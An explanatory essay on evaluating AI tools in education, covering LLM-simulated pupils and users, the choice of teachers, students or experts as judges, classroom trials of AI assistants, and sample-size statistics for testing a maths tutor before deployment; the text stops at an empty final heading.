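For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored simulated 11- and 12-year-olds in an average of 35 text chats each. The pupils ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. Each simulated pupil had a name, a gender, a type of confusion and a wrong solution to a maths problem, which it was supposed to believe was correct.

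Teachers in the larger project behind these interviews rated 79% of the chats as typical of a pupil that age. But the 12 teachers interviewed found many things missing. Ten found the simulated pupils attentive, while their real classes also include children with very little interest in being there. Eight said they hadn't seen particularly emotional responses, although real pupils who are stuck often become frustrated, afraid or embarrassed. Eight also said some of their real pupils give up or go quiet, which the simulated ones never did. Teachers often found the simulated pupils' language too complex, and one pointed out that these pupils asked no questions to help themselves understand.

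Most simulated chats can seem typical individually even if the group is badly wrong. Suppose one real pupil in five gives up. A chat in which the pupil keeps trying is then normal, but the chance that nobody gives up in 35 chats with different real pupils is about one in 2,500 (0.8³⁵ ≈ 0.0004). A teacher who rates each chat separately would have no reason to mark down any chat in a simulated set where nobody gives up.

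The ratings may also have depended on how well the lesson went. Pupils overcame their confusion in 83% of the chats that teachers called typical, but in 43% of the others. Real pupils can be stubborn, but some teachers may have marked chats with stubborn pupils as untypical because they found them frustrating.

Martynova and colleagues also found that the simulated pupils produced 68% of the words in their chats, while students in four collections of real lessons produced 12% to 34%. The comparison is rough, because some of the real lessons were whole-class maths and others were language tutoring, but the gap is very large.

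A later system, *TutorUp* (Pan, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o to play small groups of bored or unconfident pupils. Most of the 16 novice tutors who tested it found the pupils quite realistic, but two called them "too smart" and lacking in complexity. One of them added that ten-year-olds wouldn't write without grammatical mistakes. Another tutor thought the pupils were too slow because they struggled with easy sums. Both complaints can be right, since a model can write like an adult while making mistakes that are too basic for the child it is playing.

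Realism also depended on the country. One participant found the whole scenario unrealistic because, they said, children of that age in Mexico wouldn't be using computers like this.

After practising with these pupils, tutors chose more suitable teaching strategies than they did after a text-only exercise, scoring 2.47 out of 3 compared with 2.06. But the test also used simulated pupils, so it is unclear whether the tutors became better at teaching real children or only at handling GPT-4o's version of them.

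### What a simulated pupil should not know

Yuan and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "competence paradox". Like the simulated patients in the Oxford trial, a simulated pupil still has all the model's knowledge. Developers have also trained the model to correct its mistakes, but the role requires it to keep making the same mistake.

A more capable model won't necessarily simulate people more realistically. Martynova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4, playing a one-year-old, answered more logical questions correctly than the weaker GPT-3.5.

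To count as valid in Yuan and colleagues' proposal, a simulated pupil must make a given mistake wherever it applies, give explanations that fit the mistake and stay the same on equivalent questions, and otherwise perform at the expected level. For example, some pupils believe that a decimal with more digits is always larger. Such a pupil would answer as follows:

| Which is larger? | Correct answer | This pupil's answer |
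|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.64 or 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.125 or 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| 0.275 or 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The pupil gets half the questions right, and a simulator that guessed would get the same score on average. A good tutor could work out the pupil's mistake from the pattern of wrong answers and correct it, but couldn't do this with the simulator because its errors are random. A simulator can therefore have a realistic score and still be useless for testing whether a tutor can diagnose mistakes.

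Yuan and colleagues want developers to state exactly what their simulated pupil knows, where its errors come from and how it changes with teaching. They propose five levels:

- **E0:** the developer specifies none of this, as in a prompt that only says "act like a struggling pupil".
- **E1:** the pupil has a fixed set of knowledge or errors.
- **E2:** its knowledge changes with an outside signal, such as its place in the curriculum.
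- **E3:** stable misconceptions or incomplete methods cause its errors.
- **E4:** the developer has fitted its knowledge, and the way it changes, to records of real learners.

Unlike hobbies or a life story, this kind of detail directly limits what the pupil can say about the subject. It is still an untested proposal. The level describes how the developer built the pupil and doesn't measure how realistic the pupil is. An E3 pupil could consistently apply a misconception that no real child has, because only E4 requires data from real learners.

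### Staying in character

A simulated student also has to stay in character throughout a conversation. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, tested this with simulated students who had low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, such as inattention and impulsivity. Five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, played the students in conversations of nine turns. After every three turns, the simulated student completed a questionnaire about its symptoms. Three models that didn't know the assigned profile then rated the same symptoms from the student's latest messages. Both scales ran from 0 to 36.

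In free conversation about the school day, the self-reported symptoms of simulated students with high symptom levels changed by only 0.1 points, but the symptoms visible in their messages fell by 4.0 points. A developer who checked the persona only by asking about its symptoms would miss this drop, and a trainee teacher would be talking to an increasingly attentive student.

The drop shrank to only 0.1 points when the researchers used fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that free conversation may have moved on to topics where symptoms don't show, while the fixed questions kept bringing symptoms up, so the smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that the questions kept the model in character. They also warn that a persona can be perfectly consistent and still misrepresent people with ADHD. Their study didn't test whether the personas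 were accurate in this sense.

Moderate profiles were harder to reproduce than high ones. In a separate experiment with single accounts of a school day, self-ratings had a standard deviation of 5.0 points for moderate profiles and 1.8 for high ones. The figures combine different models and prompts, so part of the spread comes from differences in how the models portray "moderate". This is a problem for anyone simulating a whole class, since few real pupils are at the extremes.

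### Users who are less helpful

Simulated customers share many of these faults. They tend to be polite and patient, and to supply every detail at once. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked at 16,000 real sessions with AI assistants and found that 76% had more than one user message. In 39% of those longer sessions, the user corrected the assistant at least once.

Lv and colleagues' simulator starts from a real request and infers a person who might have made it. It also receives background facts to reveal gradually, and instructions to write short messages and check the assistant's work. An assistant trained on the resulting conversations scored 80.3% on the researchers' own test, compared with 75.6% for one trained on recorded conversations with real users. Lv and colleagues argue that recordings are at a disadvantage because they can't react to what the assistant does.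 A recorded user's wording may be realistic even when their behaviour isn't, such as when they thank the assistant for an answer it never gave. However, the users in the test were also simulated, which may have favoured the assistant trained on simulated users.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a method that aims for both kinds of realism. A program generates instructions for simulating many different users, such as a distracted commuter who answers one question at a time. A language model repeatedly edits the program, and the method keeps the versions whose simulated users resemble individual real users and, as a group, vary as widely as real users do. Simulated and real users are compared on 19 features of the conversation, such as message length and how often the user objects.

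The researchers then ran a blind test on customer-service chats. Sixteen people read 87 conversations and judged whether each customer was a human or a bot. They called the new simulated customers human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the standard simulated customers.

### What passing a blind test proves

Readers found the new customers about as believable as real ones, but with only 87 conversations from three sources, the test could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The readers also judged each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the simulated customers as a group complained too often or gave up too rarely.

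The paper's own measurements show how much a judgement of this kind can miss. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate how likely a conversation was to be human, and separately measured how closely average behaviour matched that of real users:

| | Standard simulator | New simulator | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service: classed as human | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Customer service: behaviour match | 35% | 77% | 88% |
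| General chat: classed as human | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| General chat: behaviour match | 37% | 50% | 81% |

In general chat, the classifier rated the new simulated users as highly as real people, but they still behaved very differently. The match was worst for clarification, which includes how often users ask questions or push back. The new simulated users scored 35% on this, the standard ones 37% and real people 86%. A developer would need this behaviour to be realistic to test whether a tutor handles confused pupils well.

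The classifier had learned to separate real users from the standard simulator, so a new simulator can score highly by not resembling the standard one, even if it differs from real people in some other way. The researchers anticipated this problem, which is one reason they also rewarded the program for covering the range of real behaviour.

A more useful test is whether training with simulated users improves results with real ones. The researchers trained one customer-service assistant on conversations with the standard simulator, and another on a mixture that included conversations with the new simulator. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second assistant completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the first, and took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6%.

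These results are encouraging but uncertain. If the chats were split evenly between the two versions, the seven-point difference in completed tasks has a margin of error of about 12 points. The participants were also playing customers with assigned problems, and on-screen cards suggested what they might say next. A larger trial with customers who have problems of their own would show whether the more realistic simulator produces a better assistant.

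## Teachers and students as judges of what the model produces

Suppose a chatbot explains photosynthesis to a 13-year-old. It mentions ATP, a molecule her course won't cover for another two years, and says that the oxygen plants give off comes from carbon dioxide, when it comes from water. Only the pupil knows whether the explanation made sense to her. Her teacher knows when the course covers ATP, but both of them may miss the mistake about oxygen. A biologist would spot it at once, but wouldn't know what this class has already learned.

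Simulated students can't replace real ones as judges of a model's output, so developers have to decide which people to ask. Of two recent projects with course assistants, one consulted specialists in educational software and the other asked both instructors and students.

### Measures for a textbook's chatbot

For *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), Coscia, Duwal and colleagues spent a year working with the team behind a digital textbook. Students write a summary after each page. If the software scores a summary low, a chatbot running on Llama 3 discusses a passage with the student and then advises them how to revise. The researchers wanted a better way to choose the prompt for this advice.

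They consulted learning engineers, who build educational software. Three helped choose what to measure, four helped design the displays, and 12 tested the results. No teachers or students acted as judges, although the test used real students' conversations.

The engineers described four challenges:

- getting good replies from small models that run locally and keep students' data private
- working out how the structure of a reply helps or disrupts learning
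- measuring qualities such as tone
- keeping replies tied to the passage the student has read

They started with 27 possible measures and ended with 20, in five groups. Software checks each reply for violations:

| Group | Number of measures | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 2 | The reply makes a claim that the passage doesn't support |
| Diplomacy | 3 | The reply agrees with a student's claim that the passage contradicts |
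| Disposition | 5 | The feedback is too vague to act on |
| Learning methods | 5 | The reply supplies an answer instead of encouraging the student to think |
| Response quality | 5 | The reply is too hard to read |

Some of these choices suit only this setting. The students were adults, so the engineers dropped the measures of toxic language. They also cared less about students tricking the chatbot into doing their work. For low-stakes work, such as assignments for extra credit, they preferred the chatbot to err on the student's side and keep the student working. A school that used the same chatbot with children, or for marked coursework, would need to restore some of these checks.

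The truthfulness measures are also narrower than their name suggests, because they only compare replies with the textbook passage. A true fact from outside the passage counts as a hallucination, and a reply that corrected an error in the book would count as misinformation. This comparison makes sense when the task is to summarise the passage, but it can't replace a check by someone who knows the subject.

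### When the measures and the experts disagree

In the test, the 12 engineers compared pairs of replies to 30 real conversations. The replies came from five prompts, and the engineers could see the measures for half of the pairs. Their agreement rose from 0.40 without the measures to 0.49 with them, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are below 0.67, the usual minimum for reliable ratings.

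If everyone sees the same warning beside a reply, they may all reject the reply because of the warning, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Nobody has tested how accurate these warnings are in education.

The prompt that won the most comparisons also had the most violations. It won 65% of the time overall, but when the engineers could see the measures, it only tied with the prompt that had the fewest violations. The engineers also followed judging rules, the most important of which was that a reply must not contain sentences students could copy into their summaries. One engineer ignored most of the measures because they seemed unrelated to these rules.

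Both rankings could therefore be sound answers to different questions. No students saw the replies, so the study can't show which prompt would have led to better summaries.

### The calculus assistant at EPFL

EPFL, a Swiss technical university, runs a calculus course where students can post questions beside any paragraph of the online lecture notes. Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, built an assistant to answer them. They fine-tuned (further trained) a small DeepSeek model on 2,588 past questions and the answers the instructor had written or checked.

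The course instructor chose the best of several models by rating their answers to 40 questions. Five calculus instructors then rated the chosen model's answers to 150 questions. They judged 75.3% of the answers fully correct and another 12% mostly correct. But only 44.7% fully matched the kind of help the student wanted, and the instructors rated 64% of the answers as worse than the one the student had originally received.

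The model's answers were often too long. One student asked whether they could study the limit of bₙ/aₙ instead of aₙ/bₙ. The instructor had answered in one sentence that they could, but that it changes nothing because the goal is to see that the limit isn't zero. The model wrote several paragraphs about different cases and repeated its conclusion.

On questions that several instructors rated, they agreed 92% of the time about correctness but only 62% of the time about relevance, because some saw a long explanation as support and others saw it as unnecessary detail.

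The university released the assistant in autumn 2025. It answered each question almost immediately, and the course instructor normally reviewed the answer within a day. By late November students had asked 569 questions. The instructor approved 26.3% of the answers as they were, edited 1.4%, added a comment to 27.6% and deleted 44.7%. Most of the deleted answers were too complicated or answered a different question from the one the student meant, rather than being factually wrong.

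Students were much more positive. Of the 105 survey respondents who had asked about the course material, 81% said the answers matched their questions well or perfectly, and 72% found them helpful. They were more divided about trust. While 39% trusted the assistant enough to use its answers without always checking them, about 31% did not.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the instructor judged every answer separately while students gave an overall opinion. A student who asked four questions and got two useful answers could honestly call the assistant helpful. The instructor also deleted unsuitable answers and added comments, so the survey measured satisfaction with the assistant and the instructor together. A university that used the same assistant without the daily review might get much lower ratings.

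The survey results also exclude anyone who never asked the assistant about the course. Only about a quarter of the 610 enrolled students used the forum, and some of the others may have stayed away because they didn't trust it.

Students and instructors both liked that the assistant used the course's own notation and examples, and both valued having a person check the answers. Students were as divided as the instructors about length. Of the 54 students who wrote comments, about 35% liked detailed steps and 33% preferred short hints. An answer of medium length might satisfy neither group, so it would be better to let students choose the length.

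### AI in teachers' preparation

EPFL's survey found that users were satisfied with the assistant. A randomised trial in Turkey shows that when the users are teachers, a school also needs to measure the effect on students before concluding that an assistant works.

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a June 2026 draft by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, studied 193 teachers and 2,816 students in a chain of private middle and high schools. The researchers randomly gave some teachers an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and followed the national curriculum. The others carried on as usual and were free to use other AI tools. Over ten weeks in spring 2025, teachers mostly used the assistant to write lecture notes, exercises and exams.

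Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 SD. Average results in externally run exams did not change, but they fell among students of teachers whose classes had done worse before the trial. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, puts that fall at 0.129 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. The same students' confidence fell by 0.183 SD.

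The headline of Barshay's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026) is broader than these findings. The loss of learning was limited to one group of students, and the trial's abstract gives no figure for time saved.

Other evidence on time savings often relies on teachers' own estimates. A widely quoted American figure of 5.9 hours a week comes from a 2025 Gallup survey. According to the blogger fitzyhistory, in *The Myth of AI Time Savings*, Gallup asked teachers who used AI weekly to estimate the time saved on each task to the nearest half-hour, and added up the answers. If a teacher overestimates by half an hour on each of six tasks, the total is three hours too high. Even an accurate figure would measure only the benefit to teachers, not the quality of their lessons.

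It isn't clear why the lessons became less interesting. As Barshay notes, the researchers didn't observe classes or analyse the materials, which could have contained mistakes, been pitched at the wrong level or been dull. Kirschner points out that the median conversation contained only two prompts from the teacher, and argues that teachers were handing over work they should have done themselves. That is plausible, but the record would look the same if a teacher had copied a worksheet into another program and rewritten it there.

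On average, the teachers' beliefs about whether AI helps students learn did not change during the trial, so their opinions would not have revealed the harm.

### Students' ratings and measured learning

A larger trial found almost the opposite pattern, with better exam results but no improvement in course ratings. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 7,200 students. The researchers helped instructors design AI aids for their own courses, such as practice tutors and role-play exercises, and randomly chose which classes would get the aids immediately and which would wait a term.

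Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Satisfaction in the universities' ordinary course evaluations changed by −0.11 SD (−0.31 to 0.10), so it probably didn't rise much, if at all. But in a separate survey about the aids, students in the AI classes who said the aids had improved the course outnumbered those who said the aids had made it worse by 16 to 1.

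A university that looked only at its course evaluations would have missed a substantial gain. Students' answers to the direct question were right here, but it is hard to know what they would have said about a useless tool. Only 41% of them responded, and those who liked the course also tended to like its AI aids.

Enjoyment and learning sometimes rise together. In Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those with access to AI enjoyed the task more and scored higher on a test taken without AI. Part of the gain remained a week later, but it faded among students who had the AI write for them. A survey on the first day couldn't have shown which gains would last.

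Students may also misjudge their own progress, as they did in Bastani and colleagues' maths trial. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. In a review for Microsoft, Walker and Vorvoreanu (2025) recommend designing tools to reduce this overconfidence.

The wording of a rating scale affects what it measures. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, analysed 10,235 pieces of code from a beginners' programming course at Berkeley, along with the AI tutor's feedback on each. Students' ratings of the feedback depended more on whether they had used it and whether it had worked than on whether it met eight criteria for good teaching. The scale's wording partly explains this, since its top option was "helpful, all fixed". A tutor that gave students the corrected line could earn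 that rating without teaching them anything. Niousha and colleagues do not claim that the ratings reflect learning.

Experts' ratings can differ from measured learning too. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 people took practice tests for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans by the AI tutors and particularly liked those from Anthropic's Opus models. But among the quarter of students who started out strongest in maths, four of the five largest average gains came from Google's Gemini models.

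Given this comparison, a school can't assume that the tutor with the best lesson plans will produce the largest gains. The comparison doesn't prove the experts wrong about the plans, because it was exploratory and a lesson plan is only one part of a tutoring session.

### Three reasons to trust end users

The case for letting end users evaluate a tool depends on three premises: they know the setting, they are affected by the results, and they will notice errors. The evidence is much stronger for some of these premises than for others.

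Teachers know things about their classes that outside experts don't. The EPFL instructor rejected many correct answers because they didn't suit the student, and the tutors in England changed LearnLM's drafts mainly for pacing and clarity. The gains in Li and colleagues' trial at 19 universities are consistent with this, since instructors had designed the aids for their own classes. But the trial didn't compare these aids with a centrally designed tool in similar classes, so it can't show that the instructors' knowledge caused the gains.

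The people a developer asks to judge a model also have to come from the setting where it will be used. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) describes a tutor for grades 7 to 10 that university students rated as useful and easy to use. They could tell whether the buttons were confusing, but they could not easily judge whether a 13-year-old would follow the explanations.

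Students bear the result of using a tool, but they usually rate it weeks or months before the exam that shows whether it helped. Teachers bear a different result. In the Turkish trial, any time saved would have benefited the teachers, while the students had the less interesting lessons. Sungu and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, which arises when one person acts on behalf of another but has different interests. Neither group's satisfaction can therefore be used as a measure of the other's.

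The weakest premise, at least for students, is that they will notice errors. The EPFL instructors warned that the assistant's mistakes were usually subtle and that students working alone might miss them. People who are still learning a subject often don't know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

In the GRE study, students could press a button to dispute a practice answer. With GPT-5.4 mini, they disputed about 11% of the answers to maths problems. The AI tutors whose practice problems experts preferred generally drew fewer disputes, so disputes seem to help show which tutors are better. But Northcutt and colleagues point out that a disputed answer hasn't been verified as wrong.

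A dispute rate can equal the error rate even when students miss most of the errors. Suppose a tutor gives 200 answers and 20 are wrong. Students dispute 6 of the wrong answers and 14 correct ones that they have misunderstood. Both rates are 10% (20 ÷ 200), but students have missed 14 of the 20 errors. To find this out, an expert would have to check a random sample of the undisputed answers as well as the disputed ones.

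### Which questions to ask each judge

A general question such as "Is this tool good?" invites people to judge things they can't know. It is better to give each group the questions it can answer:

| Question | Best source | When and how |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | A subject expert or a reliable answer key | On a random sample, without seeing users' ratings |
| Does it suit the syllabus and the class? | The class's own teacher | Before the teacher edits it |
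| Was it clear, and was it the help you wanted? | The student who asked | Soon after reading it |
| Did it save the teacher time? | Records of working time | Compared with similar teachers who don't have the tool |
| Did students learn more? | A test without AI | Later, compared with students who didn't have the tool |

Another language model can help with some of the checking. At EPFL, an OpenAI model's ratings matched the instructors' 55.3% of the time on average across correctness, completeness and relevance. Serious disagreements about correctness were less common. The model marked 6.7% of answers wrong that instructors considered fully correct, and 4% fully correct that instructors considered wrong. Barghorn and colleagues suggest using a model to filter out clearly unacceptable answers and leaving questions of tone and fit to instructors.

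In *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024) had GPT-3.5 predict how much pupils would learn from maths worksheets. Its predictions tended to match teachers' preferences, though teachers sometimes saw no difference between worksheets that the model rated differently. This agreement doesn't prove that either was right, because no pupils used the worksheets and the model and teachers could have shared mistaken ideas about what works.

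### Reporting disagreement

When judges disagree, a single average hides the most useful information. Suppose a teacher and the students who asked the questions rate the same 100 answers, with these made-up results:

| | Student found it helpful | Student did not |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher would keep it | 40 | 15 |
| Teacher would delete it | 35 | 10 |

Suppose a teacher approves of 55 out of 100 answers and students like 75, which averages 65%. The school should be most concerned about the 35 answers that students like and the teacher would delete. This number can't be worked out from the two totals, which are consistent with anything from 20 to 45. EPFL's published figures have the same limitation, since the students' survey wasn't about individual answers.

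The next step is to find out why the teacher and students disagreed. Some of the 35 answers that only students liked may contain mistakes the students missed, while others may simply have done their homework for them. As for the 15 answers that only the teacher liked, students may have found them confusing, or may have disliked a good hint because it left them with work to do. Their next attempt at the problem would help show which.

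If the judges disagree about a fact, an expert can settle it and the school can correct the record. If they disagree about length or style, there may be no right answer, and the school should report how many people preferred each option.

Averages can also hide differences within a group. The Turkish teachers' beliefs about AI hardly changed on average, but those who had used it more before the trial became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic.

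## How to test a tool before moving it to a new setting

Consider an invented example. A supplier has tested a maths tutor with 15-year-olds who used it in English, and 98% of its replies were correct. An American school district wants the tutor for its 11-year-olds, 40% of whom speak mostly Spanish. The district can find out whether the tutor will work there in seven steps:

1. List what differs between the supplier's test and the planned use.
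2. Separate the effect of a new mix of questions from the effect of new right answers.
3. Collect real questions from the district's own pupils.
4. Have experts check the replies for accuracy, and have teachers and pupils judge whether they are suitable.
5. Decide which results would stop the release.
6. Release the tutor under supervision.
7. Retest whenever the model or the prompt changes.

### Listing the differences

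| | Supplier's test | District's plan | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 15-year-olds | 11-year-olds | Replies are too long or use algebra the pupils haven't learned |
| Language | English | English, Spanish or a mixture | The tutor misreads the question |
| Questions | Mostly calculations | Many requests to explain a mistake | The tutor explains less well than it calculates |
| Input | Questions copied from a textbook | Questions typed from memory | Part of the question is missing |
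| Help | A teacher in the room | Some use at home | Nobody notices an error |
| Product | Last year's version | This year's version, with new instructions | The supplier's results describe a different product |

Some of these differences may cause problems only in combination. The tutor might work for 11-year-olds who write in English and for 15-year-olds who write in Spanish, but fail on an 11-year-old's misspelled Spanish. The district therefore needs to test the tutor on the combination its students will present.

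### Finding out why accuracy changes

In the supplier's test, the tutor got 99% of calculations right but only 89% of its explanations of pupils' mistakes. Calculations made up 90% of that test but make up only 60% of the district's questions. Reweighting the supplier's results for the new mix gives an expected accuracy of 95%.

The district then tries the tutor on its own pupils' questions. A specialist marks each reply twice, once by the supplier's standard and once by the local one:

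| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supplier's test | 98% |
| Supplier's results, reweighted for the district's mix | 95% |
| District's questions, marked by the supplier's standard | 92% |
| District's questions, marked by the local standard | 90% |

The new mix accounts for three points of the drop. Another three come from the tutor doing worse on these pupils' questions than on similar ones in the supplier's test. The last two come from replies that would have been right in that test but are wrong here.

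A billion has nine zeros in English, but the Spanish word *billón* means a million million, which has twelve. A tutor that tells a pupil that *un billón* has nine zeros has mistranslated the word, even though its arithmetic is fine. Punctuation can cause similar trouble. In Colombia, 1.250 usually means one thousand two hundred and fifty, so a pupil who learned arithmetic there may say that it is larger than 3. On an American test, it means one and a quarter. The tutor needs to recognise the misunderstanding and explain the American notation.

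Each part of the drop needs a different response. The district can probably fix the Spanish number words with a line in the prompt. If the tutor misreads 11-year-olds' questions, it may need a better model or a way to ask what the pupil meant. The change of mix makes the tutor's existing weakness at explaining mistakes matter more.

### Collecting real questions

The district could ask pupils in randomly chosen classes to type questions about their usual worksheets, and have a teacher answer them. With parents' permission, it would save the questions and remove names, but keep the spelling mistakes, missing words and switches between languages. Translating the supplier's questions into Spanish wouldn't be enough, because the translations would still be complete and tidy.

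You can't test a whole conversation with a list of saved questions, because a pupil's second message depends on the tutor's first reply. Whole conversations have to be tested during the supervised release.

### More schools or more questions

Chance affects the district's average in two ways. The questions it happens to mark may be unusually easy or hard, and so may the schools it happens to choose. If it tests m schools with n questions in each:

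standard error = √(between-school variance ÷ m + within-school variance ÷ mn)

The standard error is the typical distance between the test average and the true average across all schools. The between-school variance measures how much the tutor's true accuracy differs from school to school. The within-school variance measures how much individual results differ within a school. Marking more questions reduces only the second part of the formula.

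Suppose accuracy varies between schools with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, perhaps because some have many more Spanish speakers. With three schools, the standard error can't fall below:

√(10² ÷ 3) ≈ 5.8 points

The district could mark a million questions in those three schools and the error would still be 5.8 points. These are the figures for a tutor with an average accuracy of 90%:

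| Schools | Questions in each | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 6.0 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5.8 points |
| 12 | 25 | 300 | 3.3 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 2.4 points |

Ten questions in each of 30 schools give a much better estimate than 1,000 questions in each of three. With three schools, the margin is even wider than the table shows, because three results are too few to estimate reliably how much schools differ. The district's 95% margin would be about ±11 points if it already knew that the standard deviation was 10 points, but typically about ±25 if it had to estimate the standard deviation from the three schools.

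The formula assumes that the schools are a random sample from a much larger group. If a district has only three schools, it can test the tool in all of them, and then the choice of schools adds no error to the district's average. But the supplier couldn't use that average to promise the same accuracy to a school outside the district.

The district may not know in advance how many schools it needs. Matteucci and Neumann describe how to decide during a study. Researchers run a small batch of experiments, use the results to estimate how many they need, and add batches until they reach that number. Matteucci and Neumann also distinguish the conditions a study holds fixed from those it samples. A study supports generalising only across the sampled conditions. The district samples schools but tests only one version of the tutor, so even 30 schools wouldn't show how well the next version will work.

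### Writing more questions from guidelines

Some topics may come up too rarely in the saved questions to test properly. The district can write extra questions from its own teaching guidelines. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, partly automate this for fields without a large bank of exam questions. They tried their method on teaching, diet and care after a stroke:

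1. A language model extracts recommended practices from a guide and notes the goal, the situation, the action, the timing and the people concerned.
2. The model splits up passages that contain several practices, and removes vague or repetitive ones.
3. Experts check the practices that remain.
4. A model writes short scenarios in which someone fails to follow one practice, without naming it. For example, a teacher might take weeks to return marked work, which breaks the advice to give timely feedback.
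5. Each scenario becomes four multiple-choice questions. They ask which practice the person broke, why the problem arose, what to do next time, and which practice fits the case best after weighing the pros and cons.

This produced about 5,000 scenarios and 20,000 questions in each field. Three experts reviewed 50 scenarios from each field and judged 96% of them acceptable. Most of the faulty ones contained hints that gave away the answer. At that rate, about 200 of the 5,000 scenarios in each field would be faulty, so a district should have someone read the ones it plans to use.

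The teaching questions come from only 36 practices, with more than 500 questions per practice, so a model that misunderstands one practice could get hundreds of questions wrong. As with the three schools, adding more questions about the same few practices doesn't help much.

The district's own guide might say that pupils should place fractions on a number line before they learn rules for adding them. A question generated from this advice would test whether the model recognises a lesson that skips the number line, but not whether the tutor follows the advice with a real pupil. A scenario written by a model also won't contain an 11-year-old's spelling. Generated questions help cover rare topics, but they can't replace questions from real pupils.

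### Marking the replies

A bilingual maths specialist marks each reply for accuracy, the pupils' teachers say whether they would send it, and the pupils say whether it was clear. A second specialist should mark some of the same replies to show how often specialists disagree.

The district should report accuracy separately for English and Spanish. If 60% of the replies are in English, an average accuracy of 90% could mean 94% in English and 84% in Spanish. A Spanish-speaking pupil would then get a wrong reply almost three times as often as an English-speaking one.

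### Consistent but wrong

Giving the same mark every time isn't enough to make a language model's marking trustworthy, as *Validating AI-generated classroom observations* (2026) shows. The researchers had eight models rate the teaching in 12 videos of primary school lessons using TEACH, a World Bank observation framework. Each model rated every element of every lesson ten times, which produced 8,618 ratings. The researchers then compared these with scores that certified experts had agreed on.

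The models' ratings often changed from one attempt to the next, and their agreement with the experts was moderate at best. The models that agreed more closely with the experts were often less consistent.

Suppose experts give a lesson 4 out of 5. One model rates it 2 on all ten attempts, while another gives a mixture of 3s, 4s and 5s that averages 4. The first model is perfectly consistent, but its rating is wrong every time. Averaging repeated attempts would improve the second model's results but leave the first model's average at 2.

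The study includes a large number of ratings but covers only 12 lessons, so it is much better evidence about how the models' ratings vary between attempts than about how well the models would rate lessons in general.

The district can ask the tutor each question five times to see whether pupils would get different answers. It also has to mark those answers, because a tutor that gives the same wrong answer every time, such as that *un billón* has nine zeros, would pass the consistency test.

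### When there are no failures

Some failures, such as ignoring a pupil who mentions self-harm, are so serious that even a low rate matters. If a test of n independent conversations contains no such failures, the true rate may still be above zero, but by the rule of three the district can be 95% confident that it is below about 3 ÷ n.

The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate, p, could be before a clean test became unlikely. The chance of n conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

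(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is approximately p = 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 conversations without a failure, the limit is 1%. If the district's pupils have 20,000 conversations a year, up to 200 of them could still contain a serious failure. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the district would need 3,000 conversations without a failure. One failure in 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

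These figures apply only if the conversations resemble the ones the district is worried about. Three hundred ordinary chats about fractions provide almost no evidence of how the tutor responds to a distressed pupil, because distress may never have come up. The district should test that separately, with messages written by child-safety specialists.

### Messages in the same conversation

The district might have 100 conversations with ten tutor messages in each, and find no failures. The safe approach is to count conversations, because messages in the same conversation aren't independent. If the tutor misreads the problem in its first message, its next nine may all repeat the mistake. Counting conversations gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, whereas counting all 1,000 messages would give 0.3%.

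When a test does contain errors, the district can estimate how much the messages overlap. If each conversation has k messages, and r measures how closely errors go together within a conversation, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical results, then:

effective number of messages = total messages ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With ten messages per conversation and r = 0.3, the 1,000 messages provide about as much information as 270 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 3.7). If the messages contain no errors, the district can't estimate how errors cluster, so it can't use this correction.

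In the English trial of LearnLM, tutors found nothing harmful in the 926 drafts they had changed. If these drafts were independent, that would suggest a rate of harmful drafts below about 0.3%. However, many came from the same chats and all were drafts the tutors had chosen to change, so this figure is only a rough guide to the risk.

Conversations can be related too. Thirty pupils with the same worksheet may all trigger the same error, and one pupil may account for 20 conversations. The district will learn more by checking a few conversations each from many pupils in different classes.

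### Deciding when to stop

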